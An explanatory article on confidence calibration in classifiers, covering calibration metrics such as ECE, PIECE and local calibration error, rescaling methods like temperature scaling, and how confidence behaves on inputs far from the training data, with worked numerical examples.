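# Confidence calibration that depends on closeness to the training data

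## Confidence, calibration and the two kinds of uncertainty

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. For example, it might assign a photograph to one of a thousand kinds of object, or a scan to "healthy" or "diseased". Most classifiers attach to each answer a number between 0 and 1, which people read as the probability that the answer is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, describe two systems that use this number and would fail if it were badly wrong: a self-driving car that should rely more on its other sensors when its camera network is unsure what is ahead, and a diagnosis program that should pass doubtful cases to a doctor.

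Confidence calibration adjusts a classifier's stated confidence to match how often the classifier is right. The most common methods rescale the classifier's own score. A smaller group of methods also uses the input's closeness to the training data, because a classifier's accuracy on familiar inputs is weak evidence of its reliability on unfamiliar ones.

### From an input to a confidence

A neural network trained to read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28 by 28 pixel images, receives each image as a list of 784 pixel values. Each layer turns the list it receives into a new list of numbers, which is the network's representation of the image at that layer. In the later layers, images of the same digit tend to have similar representations even when their pixels differ a good deal, so many methods measure distance between these representations instead of between the raw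 images.

The final layer turns the representation into one raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits, written z, into probabilities:

probability of class k = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the network classifies only three digits and gives an image logits of 4 for "1", 3 for "7" and 1 for "9". The exponentials are 54.6, 20.1 and 2.7, which add up to 77.4. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. The network predicts "1", and its confidence is the largest of the three probabilities, about 0.71.

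The softmax divides all the probability among the known classes, so "none of these" is not a possible output. It also depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 104, 103 and 101 would give the same confidence of 0.71, so the softmax discards any information about the input that the overall size of the logits might have carried.

### What calibration requires

A classifier is perfectly calibrated when, for every value p between 0 and 1,

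P(correct | confidence = p) = p

If a classifier is calibrated, 80% of the predictions it makes with confidence 0.8 are correct. This condition applies to groups of predictions, so ten predictions at confidence 0.7 satisfy it exactly if seven are correct. Lane (2025) points out in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* that a single prediction can satisfy it only if its confidence is 0 or 1, because one prediction is either right or wrong.

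This version of the condition, top-label calibration, applies only to the predicted class, and Lane describes it as the most common. Class-wise calibration also requires the probabilities for each class to be right when each class is taken separately. Full multiclass calibration requires the entire vector of probabilities to be right together. The stricter versions matter when an unlikely outcome is dangerous. For example, a doctor may care more about the 4% probability that a program gives to a tumour than about the 71% it gives to a cyst.

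Neural networks often fail even the top-label condition. Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a small five-layer network, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. They attribute this to the training loss, which falls as the network assigns a higher probability to the true label. Once a large network classifies nearly every training image correctly, it can still lower the loss by becoming more confident. In one training run, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the network was overfitting that loss, so its accuracy improved but its probabilities got worse. Large networks are not always overconfident, however. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that some newer families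 are both highly accurate and well calibrated on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

### Measuring the gap

No finite test set holds enough predictions at exactly 0.8137 to check the condition value by value. Researchers therefore sort predictions into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the share of predictions in each bin:

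ECE = Σ over bins of (predictions in bin / all predictions) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Take 100 predictions and two bins, one for confidence up to 0.5 and one for confidence above it. The lower bin holds 20 predictions with an average confidence of 0.45, and 12 of them are correct, an accuracy of 0.60. The upper bin holds 80 predictions with an average confidence of 0.90, and 64 of them are correct, an accuracy of 0.80. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.10, so

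ECE = 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.11

The classifier is underconfident in the lower bin and overconfident in the upper one. The formula takes absolute values, so the two errors add up. Comparing overall confidence (0.81) with overall accuracy (0.76) would have given a gap of only 0.05, because the errors partly cancel. Errors in opposite directions can still cancel within a bin.

A method can also have a low ECE when its confidences are useless. Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time on half of its inputs and 50% of the time on the other half. One method distinguishes the halves and gives confidences of 0.9 and 0.5, while another gives 0.7 to everything. Both are perfectly calibrated, and with enough data both have an ECE of zero, but only the first helps anyone decide which answers to check. On a small test set, the second method can even get the lower ECE. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration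 Measure* (2025) shows that a constant, uninformative prediction can get a lower ECE than the true probabilities, because the constant's ECE includes only the sampling error of one large group.

For this reason, papers usually report two other scores alongside ECE. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −log(probability given to the true class). If the image with the logits above is a 1, it contributes 0.35, and if it is a 7, it contributes 1.35. An image whose true class was given a probability of only 1% would contribute 4.6. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other. Both are proper scoring rules, which means that on average no set of probabilities scores better than the true ones. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues,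 2019) notes that ECE lacks this property.

The informative method in the example does better than the constant one on both scores. *MACEst* (Green, Rowe and Polleri, 2021) applies the scores only to whether the prediction is correct. Calculated this way, the Brier score is 0.17 for the informative method and 0.21 for the constant one, and the NLLs are 0.51 and 0.61 (lower is better for both).

Neither the Brier score nor NLL can replace ECE, since each mixes calibration with other things. The Brier score splits into three terms, which measure how unpredictable the labels are, how well the predictions separate likely from unlikely cases, and how well calibrated the predictions are. A classifier can therefore improve its Brier score by becoming more accurate, without any change in its calibration. Ovadia and colleagues also warn that NLL can put too much weight on very small probabilities,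 and that the Brier score is insensitive to the probabilities of rare events. However, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) note in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* that the Brier score needs no bins, whereas the choice of bins can change the ECE.

### A blurred digit and a shoe

A classifier's prediction can be uncertain for different reasons. The digit network might receive a blurred stroke that half of all readers would call a 1 and half a 7, or it might receive a photograph of a shoe.

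The doubt about the stroke is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness or ambiguity in the data. The labels of a thousand more such strokes would still split evenly, so the right answer would remain 50% for each digit. More data of that kind would not improve a network that already gives that answer. The doubt about the shoe is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. The training data contains no information about shoes, and relevant new examples would reduce the doubt. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) illustrates the difference with a weather forecaster, who can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or can give a best estimate of 20% that is uncertain because they have too little data.

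Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) tested almost exactly this pair of cases in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*. They added ambiguous digits to MNIST, trained networks on the mixture, and then showed them Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. They measured the entropy of the softmax probabilities, which is high when the probability is spread over several classes and low when nearly all of it is on one. Entropy was high for the ambiguous digits, as it should be. For images unlike the training data it was arbitrary, and different networks trained on the same data could give the same image a low, middling or high value. When they trained on increasingly large portions of the digits, the entropy stayed roughly the same, which fits the idea that more data of the same kind doesn't reduce aleatoric uncertainty.

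The softmax can thus express aleatoric uncertainty fairly well, but it does not reliably indicate epistemic uncertainty. Distance from the training data may do so. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Deep Learning* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) counts test inputs that lie far from the training examples, or that have few of them nearby, as a source of epistemic uncertainty.

The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on which features the classifier receives. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts from price and floor area whether a house will sell within a month. Many houses with the same price and area have different outcomes, and more sales records would not change that. Adding each house's location would explain much of the variation, reducing uncertainty that had looked irreducible.

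Some researchers dispute that the two kinds of uncertainty can be cleanly separated. Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, as the part that more training data removes, can contradict the usual way of measuring it. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) object in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that the field uses the two terms for more than two distinct quantities. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) sets out the case of those who defend the split, which they hold makes sense relative to a stated modelling setup.

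### Gradual shift and foreign inputs

Calibration always refers to some population of inputs, and the population can change after training. Two sorts of change call for different tests.

In a gradual distribution shift, the classes stay the same but the inputs look different, because of fog, a new camera or another hospital's scanner. Every input still has a correct label, so accuracy, ECE, NLL and the Brier score all keep their meaning. The best-known test sets for this kind of shift come from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption, drawn from noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts such as heavy compression, to ImageNet's validation images at five levels of severity, which makes 75 corrupted versions. The paper also introduced smaller sets such as CIFAR-10-C. Hendrycks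 and Dietterich ask researchers not to train networks on these test sets.

Ovadia and colleagues applied 16 types of corruption at five severity levels to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and found that both accuracy and calibration got worse as severity increased. Temperature scaling, a correction that divides all logits by one fitted number, kept ECE low under mild corruption, but ECE rose significantly under stronger corruption. Results on synthetic corruption do not always carry over to the changes that occur in real use, so Roschewitz and colleagues ran their comparison on eight tasks with naturally occurring shifts, including mammograms from different scanners and tissue slides with different staining.

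An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the training data, and in most tests it belongs to none of the known classes, like the shoe. Every answer the digit network can give for such an input is wrong, so its accuracy is zero and its confidence should be low. Ovadia and colleagues trained networks on MNIST and tested them on a separate data set called Not-MNIST, where most of the methods they compared gave high-confidence predictions. Such tests usually measure whether a score separates the unfamiliar inputs from the familiar ones. This is harder when the new class resembles the old ones in style, which *COOkeD* (2025) calls near-out-of-distribution, than when the appearance changes as well.

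Some papers also call corrupted images out-of-distribution, but separating the two matters in practice. A method that gives low confidence to everything unusual will do well on shoes, but it may do badly on slightly foggy photographs that the classifier still labels correctly.

### Three sets of data, sometimes four

Calibration researchers split their labelled data into three sets. They train the network on the training set, fit the correction to its confidence on the calibration set, and use the test set only to measure the result. The calibration set is often the same validation data that developers use to choose settings.

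The training set is a poor choice for fitting a correction, because a large network may classify nearly all of its training images correctly and with confidence near 1. There would then be almost nothing to correct, however overconfident the network is on new images. Testing on the calibration set causes a milder form of this problem, because the correction has already been fitted to that sample's random variation. Guo and colleagues also assume, as post-hoc methods commonly do, that the training, calibration and test sets come from the same distribution, which is not the case under distribution shift.

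Methods that look up an input's neighbours need stored examples to search, and this can add a fourth part. Green and colleagues search a separate labelled set because their method estimates how often the classifier errs near a given input. The classifier has already fitted its training examples, so its error rate on them would be too low.

### The question of what a method may use

Suppose the blurred stroke and the shoe both receive logits of 4, 3 and 1, which give a confidence of 0.71. Green and colleagues point out that the standard calibration methods depend on the input only through the classifier's score. Such a method therefore gives the stroke and the shoe the same adjusted confidence. To treat them differently, a method needs more information, such as the distance to stored examples, the classifier's record on similar inputs or the answers of other networks. Each of these requires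 more data, computation or assumptions, and each can mislead. The methods in this field therefore differ first in what information, besides the model's own score, they use to set the confidence.

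## Why rescaling scores misses unfamiliar inputs

The standard post-hoc methods use only the model's output and differ mainly in the shape of the function they apply to it. Developers fit that function once and apply it unchanged to every later input.

### Four ways to rescale a score

Platt scaling is for problems with two classes, where a network can produce a single logit z for the positive class. It replaces z with az + b and converts the result into a probability:

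adjusted probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(az + b)))

Developers choose a and b to minimise the NLL on the calibration set and leave the network unchanged. With a = 0.5 and b = 0, a logit of 2 gives a probability of 0.73 instead of 0.88.

Isotonic regression, in its basic form, also handles two classes, but it assumes no formula. It fits a step function that never decreases as the score rises, choosing the steps that minimise squared error on the calibration set. Suppose the scores from 0.85 to 0.95 form one step, and 70% of the calibration inputs in that range are positive. Every later input with a score in that range gets a probability of 0.70.

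Temperature scaling works for any number of classes. It divides every logit by one positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

probability of class k = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The logits for the digits "1", "7" and "9" are 4, 3 and 1. A temperature of 2 halves them to 2, 1.5 and 0.5. Their exponentials are 7.39, 4.48 and 1.65, which add up to 13.52, so the probabilities are 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12. The confidence falls from 0.71 to 0.55. A temperature of 0.5 would raise it to 0.88 instead. Neither temperature changes the order of the classes, so the network still predicts "1".

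Developers usually choose the T that minimises the NLL on the calibration set. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that at this T, the average NLL equals its expected value if the rescaled probabilities were true. An overconfident network has a higher NLL than its own probabilities imply, and raising T closes the gap. Both quantities are averages over the whole calibration set, so T reflects how overconfident the network is on average for that population. The fit fails if the classifier makes no mistakes on the calibration set, which can happen by chance when the set is small. The NLL then keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the fit pushes every confidence towards 1.

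*Beyond temperature scaling* (Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2019) introduced Dirichlet calibration, a more flexible method. It takes the logarithms of the K predicted probabilities, multiplies them by a K × K matrix, adds K offsets and applies the softmax. The matrix lets the score for "7" affect the adjusted probability of "1", which can correct a systematic confusion between two classes. But the method has to fit 12 numbers for three classes and just over a million for a thousand, so it can overfit a small calibration set. It can also change the predicted class. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only method of this linear kind that never changes it.

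### Equal outputs get equal confidence

The adjusted confidence is g(f(x)), where f(x) is the model's output on input x and g is the fitted function. Two inputs with the same output therefore get the same confidence, whatever the shape of g or the amount of data used to fit it. For example, temperature scaling with T = 2 lowers the confidence for both the blurred stroke and the shoe from 0.71 to 0.55.

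No single confidence is right for both inputs, because it should be 0.5 for the stroke and 0 for the shoe. If half of all inputs with these logits were shoes, a confidence of 0.25 would be perfectly calibrated for the group, but too low for every stroke and too high for every shoe. A calibration set of digits contains no shoes, so the strokes alone determine the correction.

Neither isotonic regression nor Platt scaling with a positive a can reverse the order of two scores. If an unfamiliar input starts with a higher score than a familiar one, it can't end up with a lower score after rescaling. Rescaling can therefore work on unfamiliar inputs only if the classifier already gives them suitably low scores.

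### Confidence can rise with distance

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large family of networks makes high-confidence predictions on inputs far from the training data. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, passes on a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. As long as the same units are passing on their numbers, each logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant, so a ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, with one set of these functions in each.

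Now multiply an input x by a growing factor α, which moves it away from the origin in a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line cannot leave a region and later return to it. Since there are only finitely many regions, beyond some α the line stays in the same one forever. There, the logit of class k is

zₖ = α(vₖ · x) + aₖ

where vₖ and aₖ are fixed. The class with the largest vₖ · x eventually takes the lead, and its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α. The confidence therefore approaches 1. This holds for almost every starting input, provided that no two classes have identical vₖ in the region, which Hein and colleagues consider hardly imaginable in a normally trained network.

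A fitted temperature T only delays the rise in confidence as inputs move away from the training data. Suppose there are two classes and the larger logit leads the other by 0.5α, where α increases with distance. At α = 10 the lead is 5 and the confidence is 0.993. Dividing the logits by T = 2 reduces the lead to 2.5 and the confidence to 0.924, but at α = 20 the confidence is 0.993 again. A larger fixed T increases the distance at which a given confidence occurs, but confidence still approaches 1. To keep it from doing so, the temperature would have to rise with distance, and would then depend on the input as well as on the logits.

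The theorem applies only in part to real images, because their pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and they cannot be arbitrarily far from the training data. It also does not cover transformers, because their attention and normalisation steps are not piecewise linear. Hein and colleagues tested the effect on ReLU networks by multiplying random noise images until the confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Most of these images exceeded the valid pixel range, but after the researchers forced them back into it, at least 98.7% still got a confidence above 95% on each of the four data sets.

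Ordinary unfamiliar images gave less extreme results. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence was 0.95 on its own test images and 0.80 on photographs of house numbers, where every answer it could give was wrong.

The softmax itself does not cause high confidence far from the training data. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a sum of terms that shrink as the input moves away from the training examples. Hein and colleagues prove that the confidence of such a network falls towards 1/K, an even split among the K classes, as this distance grows.

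### A random forest tested on noise

Green and colleagues found similar overconfidence outside neural networks. They trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on the class, to read MNIST digits with about 95% accuracy. They rescaled its scores with all four methods above and compared the results with a trust score, which is high when an input is much closer to examples of the predicted class than to examples of any other class. On unseen test digits, the rescaled scores agreed well with the trust score, with rank correlations between 0.77 and 0.81.

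On 10,000 images of random noise, most of the forest's rescaled confidences were above 0.5, and about 30% were above 0.8. The trust scores were low, with 95% at most 1.05. A score of 1 means that the predicted class is no nearer to the input than the others. The rank correlations fell to between 0.06 and 0.11.

The high confidences are stronger evidence than the weak correlation, which is less surprising when nearly all the trust scores are close to 1 and so vary little. Green and colleagues attribute the high confidences to the way a classifier divides the whole space among the known classes. An input far from any boundary therefore counts as a clear case, even when no training example lies near it.

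The second test imitated data that drifts after training by adding random noise to the features of the test data and increasing it step by step. At first, the average rescaled confidence fell along with accuracy. As the noise grew, accuracy dropped to about 10%, the rate of random guessing, but the average confidence levelled off near 50%, so someone monitoring only the confidence would have missed the later decline.

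Both tests use artificial noise, and the researchers chose them to show the advantage of their own distance-based method, MACEst. The tests demonstrate that rescaling can fail badly, but give little evidence of how often it does so on realistic data.

### Where rescaling works well

On familiar data, few methods improve calibration as much as rescaling for so little effort. Temperature scaling fits one number and needs no retraining. In *Calibration in Deep Learning*, Wang (2023) attributes the popularity of Platt scaling and related methods to their simplicity and efficiency. A few hundred labelled examples can be enough. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) improved calibration on clean test images by fitting temperatures on 400 images per data set.

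Green and colleagues compared the four rescaling methods with their own method, MACEst, on seven data sets, using test data similar to the training data. The ranking varied by data set, and the differences were often within the margin of error. They conclude that any of the methods is likely to be good enough when new data will not differ much from the training data.

Temperature scaling also corrects underconfidence, which is now common in some large image classifiers. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three newer networks, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident on ImageNet. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016, and that of an older network, the Vision Transformer, from 0.038 to 0.021.

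### Recent models under shift

These gains shrink when the images change. Hekler and colleagues applied the corrections fitted on ordinary ImageNet photographs to corrupted versions at five levels of severity. The corrections helped the newer networks at the two mildest levels. But at levels 4 and 5, temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 compared with no correction.

The likely reason is that EVA was underconfident on familiar images, so the fitted temperature raised its confidence. Corrupting the images reduced its accuracy more than its confidence, which partly offset the underconfidence before scaling. After temperature scaling removed that underconfidence, the same drop in accuracy left the network overconfident.

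Results on natural changes were mixed. For ConvNeXt, rescaling helped on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs collected the same way as the original, but hurt on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because an older network misclassified them. Rescaling helped the older ResNet and the Vision Transformer on both sets, though less on ImageNet-A.

Lehmann and colleagues tested 16 image encoders, nearly all pretrained, on satellite and aerial photographs. They kept each encoder fixed and trained a linear classifier on its representation. Under simulated cloud at the middle of five severity levels, temperature scaling raised average ECE from 0.400 to 0.403 for encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images, and from 0.241 to 0.251 for those pretrained on everyday photographs. Abstaining on the least confident 10% of predictions raised accuracy on clean images but barely raised it under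 heavy corruption.

Lehmann and colleagues also found a possible cause. Corruption changed the representations from the satellite and aerial encoders less than those from the other encoders, although accuracy suffered just as much. The linear classifier therefore received nearly the same numbers as before and stayed confident. The evidence for this explanation is a correlation across encoders, although one encoder with a stable representation was the least overconfident of all. If the explanation is right, distance-based methods could also fail, because a representation that barely changes would make a cloudy image look familiar. The paper nevertheless suggests basing corrections on the representation, for example on the distance to training neighbours, but leaves open whether this improves calibration.

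Language models can have the same problem. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that temperature scaling only partly reduced Mistral-7B's overconfidence on out-of-distribution data, and that the model's most confident answers were still correct less often than their confidence indicated.

Changing the calibration set can help. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models and enlarged the calibration set by about a tenth with photographs of textures unrelated to any of the eight tasks. Temperature scaling fitted on this mixture gave the most consistent calibration under shift for single models, and it did at least as well as a newer method designed for shift. But on several tasks, calibration on familiar images got worse. One would expect this trade-off, since any reduction in confidence from a single temperature applies to familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike. Adding the textures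 often made calibration worse for ensembles of several models.

### Uncertainty about the rescaling function

One extension of Platt scaling reports epistemic uncertainty about the scaling parameters, rather than about whether an input is unfamiliar. In *Bayesian Confidence Calibration for Epistemic Uncertainty Modelling*, Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues (2021) studied networks that find pedestrians in photographs and draw a box around each one. Ordinary Platt scaling fits one best value for each parameter, such as a and b. Their method fits a probability distribution over the parameters, draws many sets of values from it and rescales the score with each set. This gives a range of possible confidences for each detection, which they summarise as a 95% interval.

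The interval is wide where the calibration set contained few similar outputs. When Küppers and colleagues calibrated a detector on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, and applied it to the more varied photographs of MS COCO, the intervals widened for detections unlike those in the calibration set. They propose using the width to warn of distribution shift. The intervals were only roughly reliable. Depending on the detector and settings, the nominal 95% intervals contained the observed rate of correct detections 73% to 99% of the time.

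The method measures similarity by the detector's output, meaning its score and, in some versions, the position and size of the box, and does not compare the images. Küppers and colleagues state that their method gives two predictions with the same 70% confidence the same uncertainty, whereas a Bayesian neural network, which places distributions over its weights, could treat them differently. For the digit network, such a method would give the stroke and the shoe the same interval around 0.55, and more calibration digits would narrow it for both.

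## Measuring calibration in sparse and dense regions

ECE groups predictions by confidence alone, so it can miss the errors that rescaling leaves in place. If a classifier is overconfident on unfamiliar inputs and underconfident on familiar inputs with the same score, the two errors cancel within a bin. Researchers have therefore proposed measures that also account for where inputs lie in the representation.

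### Zero ECE with every confidence wrong

In the earlier example of a constant confidence of 0.7, the ECE was 0, yet every confidence was wrong by 0.2, because the true accuracy was 0.5 for half of the inputs and 0.9 for the other half. Xiong, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks*, use the same numbers, with the less accurate half in a sparse region and the more accurate half in a dense one, to motivate a measure that detects such errors. It relies on an input's proximity:

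proximity of x = exp(−average distance from x to its K nearest neighbours)

They find each input's 10 nearest neighbours (K = 10) in a held-out validation set. They measure Euclidean distance between representations at the penultimate layer, just before the logits. Proximity is the exponential of the negative average distance, so it lies between 0 and 1. An average distance of 0.22 gives a proximity of 0.8, and one of 1.61 gives 0.2. Inputs in sparse regions have low proximity.

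A classifier has proximity bias if its accuracy differs between inputs that have the same confidence but different proximity. The proximity-informed expected calibration error (PIECE) includes these differences:

PIECE = average of |P(correct | confidence, proximity) − confidence|

In the example, PIECE is 0.5 × |0.5 − 0.7| + 0.5 × |0.9 − 0.7| = 0.2.

PIECE is never below ECE. At each level of confidence, ECE averages the gaps over all proximities and then takes the absolute value, so gaps of −0.2 and +0.2 give 0. PIECE takes the absolute value of each gap before averaging, so the same gaps give 0.2. The two measures are equal only when no confidence level has both positive and negative gaps.

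This holds for the true probabilities, but researchers have to estimate PIECE from a finite test set. Xiong and colleagues sort predictions into 15 equal groups by confidence and divide each into 10 by proximity. Their 25,000 ImageNet test images leave about 167 in each of the 150 cells. If the true accuracy in a cell is 80%, the measured accuracy will be off by about 2.5 percentage points on average. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier would therefore have an estimated PIECE well above zero, and part of any difference between PIECE and ECE is sampling noise.

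### A test of 504 image classifiers

To find out how common proximity bias is, Xiong and colleagues examined 504 ImageNet classifiers from timm, a public library of pretrained models. They needed to compare images that differed in proximity but had similar confidence. Comparing only accuracy in sparse and dense regions would not have been enough, because both accuracy and confidence tend to fall as proximity falls.

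For each model, they divided the images into five equal groups by proximity and kept only the highest and the lowest. They drew 10,000 images at random from the high-proximity group and paired each with a low-proximity image of similar confidence. They then repeated the process starting from the low-proximity group, and discarded any pair whose confidences differed by more than 0.05. They used a rank-sum test to check whether accuracy differed between the matched groups.

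The difference was significant at the 5% level for over 80% of the models, and for 72% after correcting for the number of tests. Most models were less accurate on the low-proximity images. Transformers had a larger bias than convolutional networks. More accurate models also tended to have a larger bias, which could explain part of this contrast, but transformers had the larger bias even among the accurate models. Temperature scaling left the bias largely unchanged.

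Xiong and colleagues suggest overfitting as a possible cause. In low-proximity regions, accuracy was about 32 percentage points lower on validation images than on training images, but in high-proximity regions it was only 0.6 points lower.

The study is better evidence that the bias is widespread than that it is large, because a test on thousands of images can detect small differences. The matching was also imperfect. High-proximity images tended to have higher confidence, and the two images in a pair could differ in confidence by up to 0.05, so this may explain some of the remaining difference in accuracy.

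Newer work accepts the finding but does not appear to have repeated the test. Barbera, Perini and colleagues (2026), in *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance*, call proximity bias well documented, citing Xiong and colleagues. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) objects that removing the bias does not necessarily improve calibration. For example, a classifier that is right half the time in both sparse and dense regions and always gives a confidence of 0.7 has no proximity bias, but its ECE is 0.2.

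### Calibration around a single input

Proximity describes how isolated an input is, but not where it lies. Two sparse regions on opposite sides of the representation can have the same proximity, so errors in them can cancel even in PIECE. Barbera and colleagues construct a case in which two regions have the same density and predicted probability of 0.6, but 55% of the labels are positive in one and 65% in the other. Grouping by density and confidence merges the regions, and their average positive rate of 60% matches the prediction.

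Luo, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2021), in *Local Calibration*, avoid this by comparing each input with the examples around it. Their local calibration error (LCE) at an input x is

LCE(x) = |Σ weightᵢ × (confidenceᵢ − correctᵢ)| / Σ weightᵢ

The sums run over the examples in the same confidence bin as x, and "correct" is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The weight, which statisticians call a kernel, shrinks as an example's representation gets farther from that of x.

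Suppose the bin holds three examples, all with confidence 0.8. The nearest has a weight of 1 and a wrong prediction, and the other two have weights of 0.5 and correct predictions. The weighted accuracy is (0 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.5, so the LCE is 0.3. Without the weights, the accuracy would be 0.67 and the gap between confidence and accuracy only 0.13.

The bandwidth determines how quickly the weights shrink. When it is very large, all examples in the bin count equally and the LCE becomes the ordinary gap for that bin. When it is very small, the LCE depends almost entirely on the input's own label. Luo and colleagues found that the largest LCE of an ImageNet classifier was 1, the worst possible value, at small bandwidths, and they recommend an intermediate bandwidth.

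They applied the measure to a ResNet-50, using a second network's representations reduced to two dimensions. In the confidence bin with the best overall calibration, confidence and accuracy differed by only 0.0061, but the average LCE was 0.0411. They conclude that the bin contained separate clusters of overconfident and underconfident predictions, whose errors cancelled out. But some of the difference may be noise, because chance errors in small neighbourhoods also raise an average of absolute values.

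*Clustered Calibration* (2025) also presents LCE as a fairer way to compare methods, because a method that fits its corrections within confidence bins has an advantage when it is scored on the same bins. But a method that fits its corrections within the neighbourhoods LCE uses could gain the same advantage.

### Grouping loss

A related measure, the grouping loss, measures how much the true probabilities vary among inputs that receive the same confidence. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) starts from a result by Kull and Flach (2015) that splits the expected value of a proper score, such as the Brier score, into the grouping loss and two other losses. The calibration loss measures how far confidence is from average accuracy at each level of confidence. The irreducible loss comes from randomness in the labels and would remain even if every predicted probability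 were right.

For the Brier score, the grouping loss is the variance of the true probabilities at each confidence level, averaged over all inputs. In the example with a constant confidence of 0.7, the grouping loss is 0.2² = 0.04, which equals the difference between the Brier score of the constant confidence (0.21) and that of a method that distinguishes the two regions (0.17).

Rescaling cannot remove this loss, because it gives equal scores equal confidence.

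The true probabilities are unknown, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound. Within each confidence bin, they fit a decision tree that divides the penultimate-layer representation into regions with different accuracy. They measure each region's accuracy on separate data and correct for sampling noise and the width of the bins. The estimate is only a lower bound because this method does not detect variation inside a region.

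On ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of ImageNet classes, most of the 15 pretrained vision networks tested had a substantial grouping loss, even after recalibration. For example, after isotonic regression, a ConvNeXt network was well calibrated overall but strongly overconfident in one part of the representation and underconfident in another. The results on corrupted images were similar. A language model that classified questions by topic showed grouping loss on five topics missing from its training, but none on the five it had trained on.

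On ordinary ImageNet photographs, Perez-Lebel and colleagues found little or no grouping loss, which seems to conflict with the proximity bias that Xiong and colleagues found there. Their different methods may explain this. Xiong and colleagues compared the two extreme fifths of the data, whereas the grouping loss covers all of it and squares the differences, so a 10-percentage-point difference in accuracy between two equal halves of a bin gives that bin a grouping loss of only 0.0025. The pattern for transformers may also depend on the measure, since on ImageNet-R a Vision Transformer had a lower grouping loss than the convolutional ConvNeXt.

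### Local calibration for every class

PIECE and the original LCE apply only to the predicted class. Barbera and colleagues extend local calibration to the probabilities of all classes. At each input, they calculate how common each class is among nearby examples, giving closer examples more weight. A classifier is locally calibrated with tolerance ε if, at every input in the data set, the differences between its probabilities and these local frequencies add up to at most ε.

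The digit network gave one image probabilities of 0.705 for "1", 0.260 for "7" and 0.035 for "9". If the weighted frequencies among the image's neighbours are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the absolute differences are 0.105, 0.040 and 0.065, which add up to 0.21. The network then meets the definition at this image only if ε is at least 0.21.

Barbera and colleagues prove that local calibration also limits proximity bias. If a sparse and a dense group receive the same predictions, their class frequencies can differ by at most 2ε in total, given enough data. The proof assumes that the local frequencies approach the true probabilities as the data grow. With finite data, the definition requires predictions to agree only with an estimate that depends on the bandwidth, so a classifier can be locally calibrated at one bandwidth but not at another. The paper also introduces LoCal Nets, a method for improving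 local calibration.

### What one label per input can reveal

All these measures pool several examples, because a single label gives very little information about the true probability that a prediction is correct. Horowitz and Gal (2026), in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, define the pointwise calibration error as the gap between the confidence at an input and this probability. If a prediction with confidence 0.7 is correct, the true probability might have been 0.5 or 0.99. More labels for the same input would give a better estimate, but as Luo and colleagues note, most data sets contain each input only once.

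Pooling more neighbours makes a local accuracy estimate less noisy. If the true accuracy around an input is 0.7, an estimate from 10 neighbours has a standard error of 0.14, and one from 100 has a standard error of 0.05. In a sparse region, however, the extra neighbours are far away, where the accuracy may be different, and this can bias the estimate. Local measures are therefore least reliable in sparse regions, where proximity bias makes them most useful. In *Local Calibration Testing in Supervised Machine Learning Models Using Input Space Kernels*, Walker, Reith-Braun and Hanebeck test models that predict numbers. They suggest repeating the calculation with neighbourhoods of several sizes, and expect consistent results where predictions are trustworthy.

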